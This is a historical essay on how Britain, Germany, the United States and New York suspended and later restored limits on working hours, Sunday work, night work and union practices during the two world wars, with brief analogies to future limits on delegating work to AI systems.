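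The Home Office issued the new general order on 9 September 1916, after what Andrews and Hobbs call prolonged criticism from all the supply departments. It covered controlled establishments and state-owned factories, and officials could extend it to other munitions work. An employer could run three shifts of up to ten hours with a weekly rest day, two shifts with a limit of 60 hours a week, or a rearranged day of up to twelve hours within the same weekly limit. Women could work up to 65 hours a week on emergency repairs to naval ships. Employers outside munitions had to return to Factory Act hours from 1 October unless they obtained a special order, which the Home Office said it would consider only for exceptional and urgent work.

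Sunday work shrank faster. Hansard records that 46 orders allowing Sunday work by women and young persons in munition factories were in force on 1 July 1916, not counting a few permissions for breakdowns and similar emergencies. The Home Office granted these orders only for exceptionally urgent work or processes that had to run continuously. Nineteen required the employer to give each Sunday worker another day off in the same week. Another fifteen were part of eight-hour shift systems with weekly or fortnightly rest. Eleven of the remaining twelve did not allow work every Sunday.

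The number doesn't show how many people worked under each order. Lord Henry Cavendish-Bentinck was also not satisfied with it, and asked whether the minister knew that inspectors had great difficulty persuading private firms to give up Sunday work while the government's own factories worked on Sundays. By April 1917 the authorities had abolished almost all Sunday work, for men as well as women, in controlled and state factories.

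Officials restored the protections that seemed to help production but left the ban on women's night work suspended. The committee considered night work undesirable for women but unavoidable during the war, and its research found no strong case against it on grounds of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue in British Munition Factories* (1917) reports that workers who alternated between day and night shifts produced about as much by night as by day. Only permanent night shifts did clearly worse. The new order let women work at night under a woman supervisor, and night work continued on a large scale until the end of the war.

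By inference, the British precedent would support a wartime limit on AI delegation only if the limit also helped production. A human check that prevented serious errors might be kept for that reason. A rule that kept people in work a machine could do faster would be closer to the case of the top caps.

Employers took time to comply. Pencavel cites medical surveys from the first half of 1916 in which most of 1,326 women in munition factories worked more than 60 hours a week. More than a third of the men over 40 in eight armaments factories worked between 70 and 100 hours. In the winter of 1916 a union paper reported an 82-hour week at a Scottish grenade works. But in 1917 factory inspectors surveyed 177 factories with 27,000 workers in the south-east of England and found only five with weeks longer than 60 hours. For 1918 the Chief Inspector reported that no women or young persons were working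 beyond the ordinary weekly limit.

A woman labour leader disagreed with the inspectors, declaring in July 1917 that "the factory act was in ruins". Andrews and Hobbs consider this too gloomy for the later part of the war, and the survey supports them, at least for one region. The women's weekly limit had apparently come back into force before the armistice, so the wartime release from it did not outlast the emergency. The situation is less clear for men, who had no statutory limit to restore.

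The government didn't follow all of the committee's advice. In 1917 the committee decided that the hours it had recommended were too long for most work, and that for some processes employers could cut the week to between 50 and 55 hours. Officials took no action on this during the war. In January 1918 an MP asked what the Ministry of Munitions was doing to put the committee's views on overtime into practice. According to Hansard (1918), the ministry replied that it avoided overtime where it could and was considering revising the order on women's hours, but admitted that some men still worked excessive overtime. Two months earlier, a ministry official had claimed that women objected to abolishing overtime because they would lose earnings.

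After the armistice, the larger reductions in working hours came through bargaining. Employers and unions in engineering and shipbuilding agreed on a 47-hour week from 1 January 1919, and the unions soon demanded 44, according to the Joint Investigation Committee's *Working Hours*. Employers replied that a shorter week was economically impossible. Most western European states legislated some form of eight-hour day by the autumn of 1919, but Britain reached roughly the same hours by collective agreement. The Factory Act still allowed 60 hours, but that limit mattered much less once a union had negotiated 47.

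The committee's work passed to a permanent research board. When an MP asked in April 1940 for a new committee like that of 1915, the Home Secretary cited the board, which was still active (Hansard, 1940). Very long hours nevertheless returned within weeks.

### The pledge to restore union practices

At a meeting with ministers at the Treasury from 17 to 19 March 1915, union leaders agreed to suspend, for the duration of the war, their own rules and customs that restricted output or limited the employment of semi-skilled workers and women. In return, the government promised to require contractors and subcontractors on war work to commit to restoring those rules afterwards. Both sides accepted that no dispute should stop production. The Munitions of War Act 1915 then gave the terms legal force.

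A schedule to the Act set conditions for departing from pre-war practice. Any departure was to last only for the war and was not to weaken the unions' claim to have the practice back. Employers had to give notice of changes where practicable and consult the workers if they asked. They also had to keep a record of each departure, open to government inspection. The record mattered because many practices were the unwritten custom of a single workshop, and after several years of war neither side could easily have proved what the custom had been.

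Dilution usually changed the job as well as who did it. Engineering firms divided a skilled man's work into simpler operations, installed automatic machines for some of them and trained women to do the rest. Early in the war, most people thought women were as efficient as men only at routine, repetitive work. As the women gained experience, more of them took over a skilled man's whole job.

The practice spread well beyond arms. The munitions Acts covered war production, while employers and workers in many staple industries made their own agreements to admit women. By the winter of 1916–17 substitution had reached almost every trade, and in April 1918 officials counted 1,816,000 women doing men's work. Andrews and Hobbs report that all the agreements included clauses to protect the standard wage and to restore the men's jobs and union rules after the war. The government worked mainly through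 conferences even where it could impose dilution, because officials believed that coercion would reduce output.

In 1917 the government sought power to extend dilution to private engineering work unconnected with the war. Engineering workers struck in May, partly over this plan and partly over conscription, and ministers dropped the proposal that summer. The episode is unusually direct evidence on whether a military exemption can spread to civilian industry. Skilled workers stopped the extension because the war effort could not do without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose this kind of leverage if AI systems came to supply the labour.

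Parliament kept the promise of 1915 by passing the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act in August 1919. Employers had two months to restore the practices they had abandoned during the war, and then had to maintain them for a year or face a fine.

By then many women had already left munitions. According to The Labour Gazette (1919), the number of women on the registers of the employment exchanges rose from 279,078 to 453,912 during January 1919. The end of war contracts is the obvious explanation, though the figures come without one. The Act cannot have caused the rise, because Parliament passed it seven months later. Much of the burden of the settlement fell on women. Ministers and male trade unionists had promised the men their places back, and the women who held those places had little say in the bargain.

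It is harder to tell how far the old practices returned. The Act gave the unions a legal right to them, but it could not undo the reorganisation of the workshops. A custom that reserved a lathe for a fully trained turner had little value if the firm had split his job into several operations and bought automatic machines to perform them. Andrews and Hobbs found that these changes reduced the need for all-round craft skill and that boys' training for skilled trades had declined during the war. The guarantee expired in the autumn of 1920, as a severe slump was beginning. In 1922 the engineering employers won a dispute over managers' control of the workshop after locking out the main union.

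The government kept its promise of restoration, but only for a year and in workshops that had changed. A pledge to return work from AI systems to people after a war would face the same difficulty. The longer the war lasted, the fewer people might still know how to do the work, and keeping a record of past practice would not train new people.

### War clauses in labour conventions

In November 1919, three months after the Restoration Act, the first International Labour Conference met in Washington and adopted the convention on industrial hours. Article 14, the convention's war clause, left suspension entirely to each government.

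British practice by then imposed several conditions that Article 14 does not. Employers had to apply for a special order to exceed the limits, orders allowing Sunday work came with compensating rest, and the bargain with the unions required consultation, a written record and eventual restoration. Britain never ratified the convention, so Article 14 did not govern British hours in the next war.

Article 5 of the Night Work (Women) Convention (Revised) of 1948 lets a government suspend the ban on women's night work when "in case of serious emergency the national interest demands it". This is a lower threshold than a danger to national safety, and it resembles the "national interest" test that proved hard to administer in Britain in 1915. But the government must first consult the employers' and workers' organisations concerned, and it must notify the International Labour Office in its annual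 report on the convention. That report may arrive months after the night shifts begin, and the article sets no date for them to end.

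## Britain and Germany in the Second World War

Britain entered the Second World War with stricter factory law than in 1914 and good evidence that very long hours in the First World War had produced few extra shells. Officials relaxed the law cautiously for the first nine months. When France fell, they dropped most of that caution within weeks, and it took nearly three years to get hours back under control, even in the state's own arms factories.

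### The Factories Act and Regulation 59

The *Factories Act 1937* generally barred women and young persons from Sunday work and limited a factory to 100 hours of overtime a year. It cut the weekly limit for women, and for young people aged 16 and 17, from 60 hours to 48. From July 1939, those under 16 could work only 44. Men still had no statutory limit, but most engineering firms followed a union agreement for a 47-hour week with up to 30 hours of overtime a month.

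The Home Secretary could raise the limit for under-16s to 48 hours, one industry at a time, after an inquiry. In July 1939, six weeks before the war, an MP complained that the Home Secretary had made "very wide use" of this power, which nobody had expected when Parliament granted it (Hansard, 1939). Exemptions could evidently spread in peacetime too.

For emergencies, section 150 repeated the Crown-work test of 1901, which the government had outgrown within ten months in the previous war.

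This time the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* gave ministers a wider power from the start, allowing them to suspend any enactment. They used it to make Defence Regulation 59, which enlarged the scope of section 150. Sir John Anderson, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in November 1939 that he had still granted most exemptions under section 150 itself, and that he had not exempted any factory from the whole Act (Hansard, 1939). In December the Home Office had to deny that Regulation 59 had displaced the Factories Act (Hansard, 1939). It had issued a similar denial in 1915, but only after employers had acted on a similar rumour for most of a year.

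In May 1940, a second statute extended the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* for a year and let Parliament renew it annually by resolution. The new statute also gave ministers power over people's labour, whereas the 1939 Act had expressly ruled out industrial conscription.

### Exemption orders before Dunkirk

Inman (1957) explains in *Labour in the Munitions Industries*, the official history, that officials had agreed before the war that the supply departments could let contractors employ women for up to 60 hours a week if the factory inspectors confirmed it. By the end of 1939 the Home Office had replaced this procedure with orders for individual factories. An inspector had to be satisfied that the overtime was necessary and that working conditions were good enough. These orders rarely allowed more than 57 hours, and often 54 or less.

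The Commons debated the orders on 9 May 1940, the day after the Norway vote that brought down Neville Chamberlain. Few members stayed for it. Osbert Peake, the Home Office under-secretary, said the department had made 2,914 orders by 27 January and 3,503 by 6 April, so the monthly rate had more than halved. Orders still in force covered 2,616 of about 240,000 factories (Hansard).

That is about one factory in ninety, but those factories could have employed a much larger share of the workforce. Two Labour members, Rhys Davies and George Ridley, pressed Peake for the number of workers. He replied that only a special census could produce a reliable figure, because staffing and the use of overtime changed so often, but he promised to look into it.

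The Home Office preferred shifts to long overtime, and had made 57 orders allowing women to work at night, nearly all for arms production. Ridley, who had worked nights himself, wanted officials to demand abundant proof that such work was necessary. Davies described women who lived in Blackpool and worked at a munitions factory near Chorley. Their shifts were well within the legal limits, but they got up at four in the morning and could not get home until ten at night. Much of that time was lost to poor transport, which the government had since improved.

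Ridley objected most to the work of boys of 14 and 15, who heated rivets and helped at drop hammers. The Home Office was reluctant to refuse longer hours for these boys if a team of adults depended on them. It had made 439 orders letting under-16s exceed 44 hours, but by early February it had not renewed 312 of them. It allowed no night work by boys under 16 or girls under 18, whereas in the previous war boys of 14 could work at night. Davies complained that Westmorland's education committee was willing to overlook absence from school by children who were working on farms.

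Members also discussed a recent report by the Industrial Health Research Board, the state body that had taken over the fatigue research of the previous war. The report warned that excessive hours were not worthwhile even if output was all that mattered. Earlier that day a spokesman for the Ministry of Supply, which ran the state arms factories, had apparently not heard of the report, but Peake assured the House that the ministry knew it well.

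### The summer of 1940

Later that month the British army began to evacuate from Dunkirk. Factories stopped observing the formalities of exemption orders, and men, women and young persons worked whatever hours their employers wanted. Officials told aircraft firms to work all the hours necessary and promised to repay the cost. Investigators who visited state ordnance factories at Woolwich, Birtley and Nottingham found ten- or twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. Many workers were taking time off anyway, sometimes by a rota they had arranged among themselves, but the investigators still found definite signs of fatigue.

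The Minister of Supply, Herbert Morrison, ordered seven-day working on urgent contracts until further notice. In June, H. M. Vernon, who had measured the output of the Birmingham fuse turners in 1915 and 1916, published a protest, *Output and Hours*. He calculated that the order meant about 73½ hours a week in most of the factories, and 77 for many workers on the Clyde. He predicted that Sunday work could start to reduce output within a few weeks, and that a six-day week of 63 hours would produce at least as much as seven-day working.

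Ministers therefore repeated the mistake of 1915, even though the research had been published and its author objected. There was some case for the decision, at least in the first weeks. Vernon's old committee had made an exception for "quite short periods" of continuous work, and a country expecting invasion might reasonably accept lower output in September to get extra guns in June. Keeping those hours long after the immediate danger had passed is harder to defend.

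Ernest Bevin, the new Minister of Labour, took over the factory inspectorate in June. He later recalled a "wild rush" after Dunkirk, when the whole administration of the Factories Acts seemed in danger of breaking down (Hansard, 1942). Also in June, a general order for engineering and shipbuilding limited women and young persons over 16 to 60 hours, and those under 16 to 48. By November this order covered the great majority of departures from the law on hours (Hansard, 1940).

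The 60-hour ceiling set in 1940 was lower than the one in the general order of 1915, but the peacetime limit had fallen further in the meantime. Not counting any overtime allowed under peacetime law, the 1940 order lengthened the legal week by a quarter, twice the proportional increase of 1915.

### Bringing hours down

In July 1940 Bevin proposed a limit of 60 hours for men as well, with regular rest days. The Engineering Employers' Federation had already given its members similar guidance. Inman's account gives the later targets, which ministries recommended to most private firms but did not impose.

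| Date and measure | Men, hours a week | Women, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 47 by agreement; about 54½ with overtime | 48 by law, plus limited overtime |
| Exemption orders, late 1939 | No limit in practice | Usually 57 or less |
| General order, June 1940 | No limit | 60 |
| Bevin's proposal, July 1940 | 60 | 60 |
| Departments' target, November 1941 | 60 | 55 |
| Departments' target, September 1943 | 55 | 50 |
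| Usual week in engineering, June 1945 | 47 | 47 |

Factories were slow to follow. In July 1942 men in two-thirds of the state engineering ordnance factories still worked more than 60 hours a week, and in three factories the week reached 70 hours. At the end of that year over 13,000 factories had permission to employ women for longer than the Act allowed, and about half of these could employ them for 55 to 60 hours a week. By March 1943 all the state ordnance factories except one at Poole had kept within 60 hours for men and 55 for women.

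The trouble arose partly because ministries worked against each other. In January 1941 Lord Beaverbrook, the Minister of Aircraft Production, telegraphed 129 contractors asking them to assure him that work would continue throughout Sundays. When Bevin objected, Beaverbrook replied that he had meant the machines should keep running and that Bevin could arrange the workers' days off, but nobody explained this to the contractors. In 1942 some production officials at the Ministry of Supply were urging private firms to work longer while the ministry cut hours in its own factories.

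Many workers also opposed shorter hours, because overtime had become part of their income and Sunday work earned double pay. Merseyside's shipyards were an extreme case. In the summer of 1942, most of them worked every Sunday, and the normal week was 70½ hours. The boilermakers' delegate thought output could rise by a quarter if hours fell, but the unions wanted higher wages in exchange for giving up Sundays. When the local shipyard controller banned most Sunday work in 1943, a mass meeting of 5,000 workers protested to the Prime Minister. Employers and unions then settled on two Sundays and two Saturday afternoons a month. Workers may therefore oppose the return of a rule that protects them if they earn enough from its suspension.

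In December 1942 the Industrial Health Research Board began to compare output before and after cuts in hours among 21 groups of ordnance workers. Hourly output rose in 15 groups, but changes in product design and factory layout could also have raised it, and the board could not separate the causes. The Ministry of Supply's chief medical officer pointed out that the sickness rate was almost twice as high in engineering ordnance factories as in those that made or filled explosives, where hours were shorter. The difference in hours may partly explain this, but the work was also different.

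Inman concludes that managers learned more from watching their own factories than from official advice. In 1944 and 1945 the motives changed. Employers worried about the cost of overtime as peacetime competition approached, arms orders fell and fuel was short. That autumn, shipbuilders on the Clyde and the north-east coast abolished regular overtime without consulting the Admiralty or getting the unions' agreement. Workers on the Tyne, faced with lower earnings, responded by refusing any overtime.

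### Doctors, canteens and tied workers

The emergency powers that loosened the rules on hours also created new duties for employers. In July 1940 Bevin issued the Factories (Medical and Welfare Services) Order, which let officials direct a firm to appoint a works doctor. By February 1941 his department knew of 34 full-time and 103 part-time appointments since the order (Hansard, 1941). A year later he said that he had not yet needed to direct any firm (Hansard, 1942). In two years the number of full-time works doctors rose from 35 to 150, and the number of part-time ones rose from 70 to 550. The order does not account for the whole increase, because large new factories had other reasons to hire doctors.

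Northern Ireland's version, the *Factories (Medical and Welfare Services) (Northern Ireland) Order, 1942*, was made under Defence Regulation 60, whereas Regulation 59 of the same code released employers from the factory acts.

Canteens also spread quickly. Among factories that did government work and employed more than 250 people, the number with canteens rose from 1,650 in January 1941 to 3,540 in April 1942. Bevin also brought large building sites under a welfare order for the first time. He hoped to keep most of these changes after the war and complained that the country had let factory canteens decay after 1918.

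Under the Essential Work Orders, which Bevin introduced in March 1941, workers at firms officially listed as essential could not leave without permission. The firms could not freely dismiss them either, and had to guarantee them a minimum wage and meet welfare standards. The orders treated workers and employers more evenly than the leaving certificates of 1915 had. Inman notes that some unions objected in 1941 when employers used the orders' disciplinary clauses to enforce overtime beyond the agreed 30 hours a month. Their members were willing to work the hours, but the unions objected on principle. The government overcame their objections.

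### What ended and what stayed

Britain ended some exemptions for civilian industry during the war. After Japan entered the war, Britain suddenly needed more cotton goods, but many cotton workers had moved to munitions, so Bevin let the mills work 52 hours a week. He ended that order in August 1942, once the industry had reorganised, and had already ended a similar one for the potteries.

The general order for engineering, which Bevin had reissued in 1941, was still in force in May 1947, but it applied only to factories with written permission. About 15,000 factories had permission in wartime, and within two years of peace fewer than 400 did (Hansard, 1947). Even the wartime number was only about one in sixteen of the country's 240,000 factories. Many of those factories were very small, so the share of women working under an exemption must have been larger, but there is no count of them.

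The power to grant exemptions lasted much longer. In 1958 ministers could still use Regulation 59 to relax the rules on working hours for women and young persons and on steam boiler inspections, and two general exemptions on hours were still in force (Hansard, 1958). Parliament let the regulation continue until December 1959. By January 1965 the Minister of Labour was making special exemption orders for women and young persons under the permanent Factories Act of 1961 (The Gazette, 1965). This looks like a ratchet effect, since the power to exempt persisted even though employers had come to use it less.

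The British government withdrew the Essential Work Orders in stages after the war. In 1947 it brought back a milder control over hiring, which lasted until 1950.

### Germany's retreat in 1939

Germany both suspended and restored its labour rules faster than Britain did. At the outbreak of war, the Nazi government lifted the legal limits on men's working hours. The War Economy Decree of 4 September 1939 abolished extra pay for overtime and for work at night, on Sundays and on holidays, and the government also suspended paid leave. Workers were expected to work longer hours for less money and had no independent unions to object, because the regime had destroyed them in 1933.

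Within months the government reversed much of this. In November it restored paid leave and the premiums for night, Sunday and holiday work. In December it set a normal limit of ten hours a day, with exceptions, and restored extra pay beyond the tenth hour. The rest of the overtime premium returned in 1940. The historian Tim Mason attributed the reversal largely to workers, who stayed away, refused extra shifts and worked more slowly. Other historians dispute how much of this was political opposition, but tired or resentful workers could reduce output whatever their politics.

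Nazi Germany's retreat suggests that a government doesn't need elections, a free press or legal unions to restore a rule it suspended in wartime. Depending on people who can withhold effort may be enough. In Britain, fatigue and absence also gave managers a reason to cut hours, although Parliament and the unions had a say too.

The German concessions had limits. By 1944 the regime held millions of foreign forced labourers, whom it could starve and punish with far less concern for their morale. That year it also imposed a 60-hour week on German workers. This resembles the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect when AI replaces human labour.

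## United States labour law in both world wars

The United States had no national cap on adult working hours in private industry in either world war. From 1938 the Fair Labor Standards Act made many employers pay time and a half for long weeks, but employers who paid it could ask for any number of hours. The firm limits were Congress's cap on the working day on federal public works and many states' restrictions on the hours of women and young people, which were similar to Britain's. Presidents could suspend the federal cap by order, while state officials mostly relaxed their limits one factory at a time.

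In 1917 American officials could already draw on some European experience. A US Children's Bureau report from that year, reproduced by the digital library FRASER (1917), described how England, France and later Italy had begun to restore their labour laws. The unemployment of the war's first months had given way to a shortage of workers, and these countries had found that the rules helped output. Other countries had hardly relaxed their rules. The bureau knew of no special exemptions in Hungary, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand had kept their child-labour and school-attendance laws, apart from a little extra overtime in the state of Victoria. These last three were far from the fighting, so keeping the rules may have been easier for them.

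### The eight-hour law on government work

An 1892 act, amended in 1913, limited government labourers and mechanics on public works to eight hours per calendar day, "except in case of extraordinary emergency". In practice, presidents decided what counted as such an emergency.

Congress added a second power on 4 March 1917, in an act that mainly funded the navy. In a "national emergency", the president could suspend the eight-hour limits for people working under government contracts, not only naval ones, provided that they received at least time and a half after eight hours. Wilson (1917) used this power in *Executive Order 2572* on 3 April, three days before Congress declared war. He suspended the limits for thirty days so that the Department of Agriculture could distribute seeds faster.

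Later in April, *Executive Order 2605* (Wilson, 1917) combined the two powers. Wilson declared the war an "extraordinary emergency" under the 1913 law, so the Secretary of War could require longer hours from government workers as well as contractors' employees. He applied the naval act's overtime rate to both groups. The order had no fixed end date and ran until the emergency passed or he issued further orders. In September, *Executive Order 2705* (Wilson, 1917) used the naval act again for the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory.

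Franklin Roosevelt's orders in the Second World War relied on the older emergency exception rather than the power of 1917, because they covered workers employed directly by federal agencies. For example, *Executive Order 9251* (American Presidency Project) exempted the Civil Aeronautics Administration in October 1942 for work on landing areas, air navigation facilities and other public works that its head might specify. In December, *Executive Order 9290* (Roosevelt, 1942) exempted the War Department, whose public works included storing and moving war materials and embarking troops. In May 1944, *Executive Order 9441* (Roosevelt, 1944) added the Veterans' Administration, which needed to build, repair and run facilities for treating veterans. In each case, Roosevelt gave a shortage of skilled or other manual labour as the reason.

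All three orders were to last as long as the national emergencies that Roosevelt had proclaimed in September 1939 and May 1941, before the United States was at war. The War Department's order was still on the books in October 1947, more than two years after Japan surrendered, when Harry Truman replaced it with a new suspension. Truman's order, *Executive Order 9898*, also in the American Presidency Project's collection, explained that Army and Air Force employees were working on the same projects as contractors' employees, who worked more than eight hours a day, and that the projects were often delayed because the government's workers could not keep up within their limit.

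People could make the same argument against limits on AI delegation. If a contractor could hand work to AI systems while the government office working alongside it had to use people, the office would look like the cause of any delay. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure between competing firms and states, and the order of 1947 suggests it can also arise within a single building project.

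In May 1947, Truman stretched the idea of an emergency to cover track repairs on the Alaska Railroad. Wartime traffic had worn out the track, and crews could repair it only during the short summer. Truman found that this was an extraordinary emergency and suspended the eight-hour limit for six months (Truman Library, *Suspension of Eight-Hour Law as to Work by the Alaska Railroad*). The work was urgent and the railway supplied military posts, but the short repair season was a predictable constraint that recurred every year.

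| Date of order | Employer | Duration | Overtime at time and a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1917 | Contractors for the Department of Agriculture | 30 days | After 8 hours a day |
| 28 April 1917 | War Department and its contractors | The emergency, or until further orders | After 8 hours a day |
| 3 October 1942 | Civil Aeronautics Administration | The emergencies proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 | After 8 hours a day |
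| 28 December 1942 | War Department | The same emergencies | After 8 hours a day |
| 11 May 1944 | Veterans' Administration | The same emergencies | As existing law provided |
| 9 May 1947 | Alaska Railroad | Six months | After 40 hours a week |
| 14 October 1947 | Departments of the Army and the Air Force | Until 1 July 1948 | After 8 hours a day |

Presidents nearly always kept the overtime premium when they lifted the limit on working hours, whereas Germany had abolished overtime premiums in September 1939. The premium gave American agencies a reason not to waste overtime, though it also gave workers a reason to want overtime. The Alaska order weakened the premium by letting a labourer work four ten-hour days without earning it.

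These suspensions outlasted the war, so they fail one part of the test for whether an exemption swallows its rule. But they were narrow, applying only to manual workers on public works and often only to projects that an agency head considered essential. The emergency exception also long predated the war. Truman's orders show how loosely a president could read it, but they are weaker evidence of a ratchet effect than a new wartime power that survived into peacetime would be.

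### New York's dispensations

New York law entitled factory workers to one day of rest in seven. It limited women in factories to 48 hours a week and barred them from working after ten in the evening, or after nine if they were under 21.

Governor Herbert Lehman moved to loosen these rules within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to the New York State Archives in *War Emergency Dispensation Committee*, he authorised the Industrial Commissioner, who ran the state's labour department, to grant six-month dispensations to manufacturers that applied individually. In January 1942 the legislature approved the procedure and validated every decision the commissioner had already made.

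For some weeks, an official had been using a governor's authority to release employers from statutes, which is close to what the English Bill of Rights had forbidden the crown to do. The retroactive approval may mean that somebody doubted whether Lehman could act alone. It also protected employers who had relied on early dispensations. The legislature added standards and limits for future grants, which gave it some control over the policy, but only after the policy had started.

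The procedure was fast. The commissioner could grant a provisional dispensation for up to a month while officials considered the case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943), summarising the state labour department's analysis, reports that 86 per cent of employers received a provisional dispensation within a week of posting their request. Officials reached a final decision in less than two weeks in just over half the cases. When a decision took more than a month, the employer had often left out information.

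Between 8 December 1941 and 31 July 1942, 1,770 plants applied for relief. Officials refused only 16 per cent of the applications, though they cut back some of the others, especially where they thought an employer had exaggerated the need. The low refusal rate may mean that officials were lenient, or that employers asked mainly for what they expected to get.

The department also counted the workers involved. Peake had told the British House of Commons that such a count would require a special census. The table covers grants made from December 1941 to May 1942. Some plants received more than one kind of grant, so the first three rows add up to more than the fourth.

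| Type of dispensation | Plants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of rest in seven | 661 | 230,141 | 12,350 |
| Hours of women in factories | 458 | none | 54,272 |
| Other working conditions | 247 | 22,579 | 19,800 |
| Any of the above | 946 | 240,030 | 58,943 |
| Fingerprinting only | 316 | 69,109 | 12,699 |
| All dispensations | 1,262 | 309,139 | 71,642 |

The total of 380,781 workers overstates how far New York relaxed its limits on work. A quarter of the plants wanted dispensations only to fingerprint their employees, which the Army and Navy favoured to safeguard war plants. Excluding those plants, dispensations affected about 299,000 people in 946 plants, some of whom may not have worked the extra hours. But even the lower figure is large for the first half-year of a war, and most of these people were men who lost a guaranteed day of rest, which Britain's factory law had not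 given men.

On 31 May 1942, dispensations covering 224,588 men and 45,291 women in 888 plants were still in force. Another 98 plants had provisional dispensations while they waited for a decision on a new request or a renewal.

### Longer weeks, night shifts and days of rest

Early in the war, employers who could not find more skilled workers or machines asked to run seven days a week. Up to the end of May, about three-quarters of the dispensations from the day-of-rest law allowed continuous seven-day schedules. The rest usually allowed six seven-day weeks in six months. Every order required that employees be willing, though a worker whose foreman and workmates all expected him on Sunday may have found it hard to refuse.

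In June and July the pattern reversed, and 86 per cent of the new dispensations allowed only a specified number of seven-day weeks. The state's analysts thought that employers had adjusted, realised the war would be long and begun to conserve their workers. Officials may also have encouraged the change, since they considered these limited dispensations sufficient for war industry. The change took about half a year, far less time than in British state arms factories.

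The weekly limits for women loosened moderately in most plants. The most common longer schedule was 54 hours, which 226 plants could use for 19,487 women. Another 10,583 could work 55 or 56 hours, and about 3,000 could work 60, most of them outside the New York City area. The dispensations also let 250 plants employ nearly 25,000 women at night. About two-fifths of the women on night shifts finished by midnight, but roughly 7,000 worked a third shift that ended at 5 a.m. or later.

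Night work was partly an alternative to long days, because a plant that ran two or three shifts could use its machines for longer without lengthening anyone's day. In June and July two-thirds of the dispensations on women's hours were for multiple shifts, up from about half before. Forty-four plants changed their shift systems in the first six months, nearly all to add shifts, and expected to employ about 6,700 more women. Relaxing the ban on night work therefore helped New York stay closer to its weekly limit, much as the British munitions order of 1916 had done.

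Women sometimes influenced shift schedules. One plant went back from two shifts to one because the women objected to working until one in the morning at a site that was hard to reach.

It is harder to tell how much of the extra time served the war, a problem White Ridley had faced in 1900. New York at least recorded that 60,258 of the 78,645 women in plants with dispensations on women's hours were on war work. The dispensations covered only 54,272 women, including some not yet hired. Many of these women were in trades that had long employed them, including 5,125 in textile mills and 3,649 in clothing plants. Almost 10,000 were in iron and steel plants.

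Dilution played a smaller part at this stage. Only 164 of the 1,434 plants that asked for dispensations reported women doing work that men had done before. Those women's starting pay averaged 46 cents an hour, compared with 50.3 cents for men in the same jobs.

### Essential civilian industries

In 1943 the New York legislature extended the dispensing power to all essential civilian industries, about a year after approving it for war industry. Critics of military exemptions fear this kind of expansion, and legislators made it openly, by statute.

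The labour market helps explain the timing. ibiblio's *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter from a history of the American war administration, reports that unemployment fell from about nine million in July 1940 to 780,000 in September 1943. By then almost everyone who would willingly take a job had one. Textile mills, foundries and lumber camps lost workers to war plants because their pay was too low or their conditions too poor. Textile mills kept losing workers until the end of the war, which mostly reduced civilian supplies. A civilian factory that had lost a third of its workers to a shipyard could fairly argue that the war had caused its shortage, even if it had never made anything for the army. Britain's Home Secretary had accepted the same argument in June 1915.

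Officials still had to decide which plants were essential. In Buffalo, federal officials set up a priorities committee in June 1943 and sorted plants into four groups: first priority, second priority, other essential plants, and the rest. The federal employment service then sent skilled workers to the first group before the others. New York's officials may have used different lists when they granted dispensations.

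New York's published counts end in July 1942, before the exemption was extended to civilian plants, so they don't show how many of those plants used it. Nearly all manufacturing industries had become eligible, but it is unclear how many workers the exemption reached. Each plant still had to apply, which distinguished New York's system from a general suspension.

American workers also remained free to leave their jobs, a freedom many British workers had lost. Congress never passed a national service law, and local schemes to stop war workers changing jobs relied on employers' voluntary cooperation. Under these schemes, an employer was not supposed to hire someone from another essential firm without a certificate that the worker was available. A worker whose employer refused to issue a certificate could apply to the employment service or get himself fired. More than 6 per cent of manufacturing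 workers quit in September 1943. A firm that used its dispensation to demand exhausting hours risked losing workers.

### Workers aged 16 and 17

A later amendment let New York grant dispensations for workers aged 16 and 17. A special committee of the state's War Council, rather than the Industrial Commissioner alone, handled these cases. The committee consisted of two labour leaders, two industrialists and a legislator as chair, at first Assemblyman Irving Ives.

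The committee limited these workers to 10 hours a day and 50 a week. It barred seven-day weeks and work after midnight, and required a half-hour lunch break. The New York State Archives note that each business was inspected before the committee approved an application, and that approval was "by no means guaranteed". The inspection rule probably applied only to these cases, because in 1942 officials had answered most requests for adult workers within a week, which left little time to visit the plant.

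New York's safeguards were tighter for minors than for adults, even though the exemption had expanded to include minors. An employer could not use it to have a 16-year-old boy work 60 hours, although the state had allowed some women to work that long.

Practice elsewhere was more uneven. Voyta Wrabetz, of Wisconsin's Industrial Commission, described it in an October 1943 speech to the association of state and Canadian labour officials that he led. The speech appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Laws and Their Administration, 1943* (1944). He said that women and children had largely staffed the canneries that season, and that large harvests and bad weather had sometimes made long days necessary. He wanted canneries to use young people on those days only if a physician had found them fit. He also thought states could not and should not require full-time school attendance in the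 circumstances, but should insist on some contact with a school.

Although Wrabetz was a labour official, he treated full-time schooling as something the war could interrupt. He proposed fitting classes around factory shifts so that the interruption would be only partial. A medical certificate and a few hours of school were weaker protections than New York's fixed ceiling of 50 hours, because a doctor or an employer could interpret them loosely.

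### How other states relaxed their rules

Wrabetz distinguished states whose labour departments already had the power to issue orders in an emergency from states whose legislators had since given such a power to labour officials or the governor. In his account, the states exempted only individual establishments that needed relief, for limited periods and never beyond the emergency. He expected the basic standards to return automatically afterwards.

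His rule was that officials should allow an exception only when it was absolutely necessary, and never when it would reduce production over time. The second condition is consistent with the British research on fatigue.

Wrabetz overstated how uniform the system was. He told the meeting that the states had "undoubtedly" mostly kept to a weekly day of rest and had limited women to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Yet New York alone had authorised longer weeks for tens of thousands of women in the first six months. BusinessWeek also reported in 1943 that Indiana and Wyoming had suspended all limits on women's working hours. These suspensions did not require each plant to show need. Arkansas, according to the same report, was introducing a 48-hour week for women, so not all legislatures were relaxing their limits.

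State labour laws for women differed enough that the federal Women's Bureau published a guide to them. *State Labor Laws for Women with Wartime Modifications* (Sullivan and Buchanan, 1945) describes the laws as of December 1944 in five parts, covering hours, plant facilities, prohibited occupations, maternity and industrial work at home. A woman who moved from New York to Indiana for a war job might lose every legal limit on her hours, even if she stayed in the same trade.

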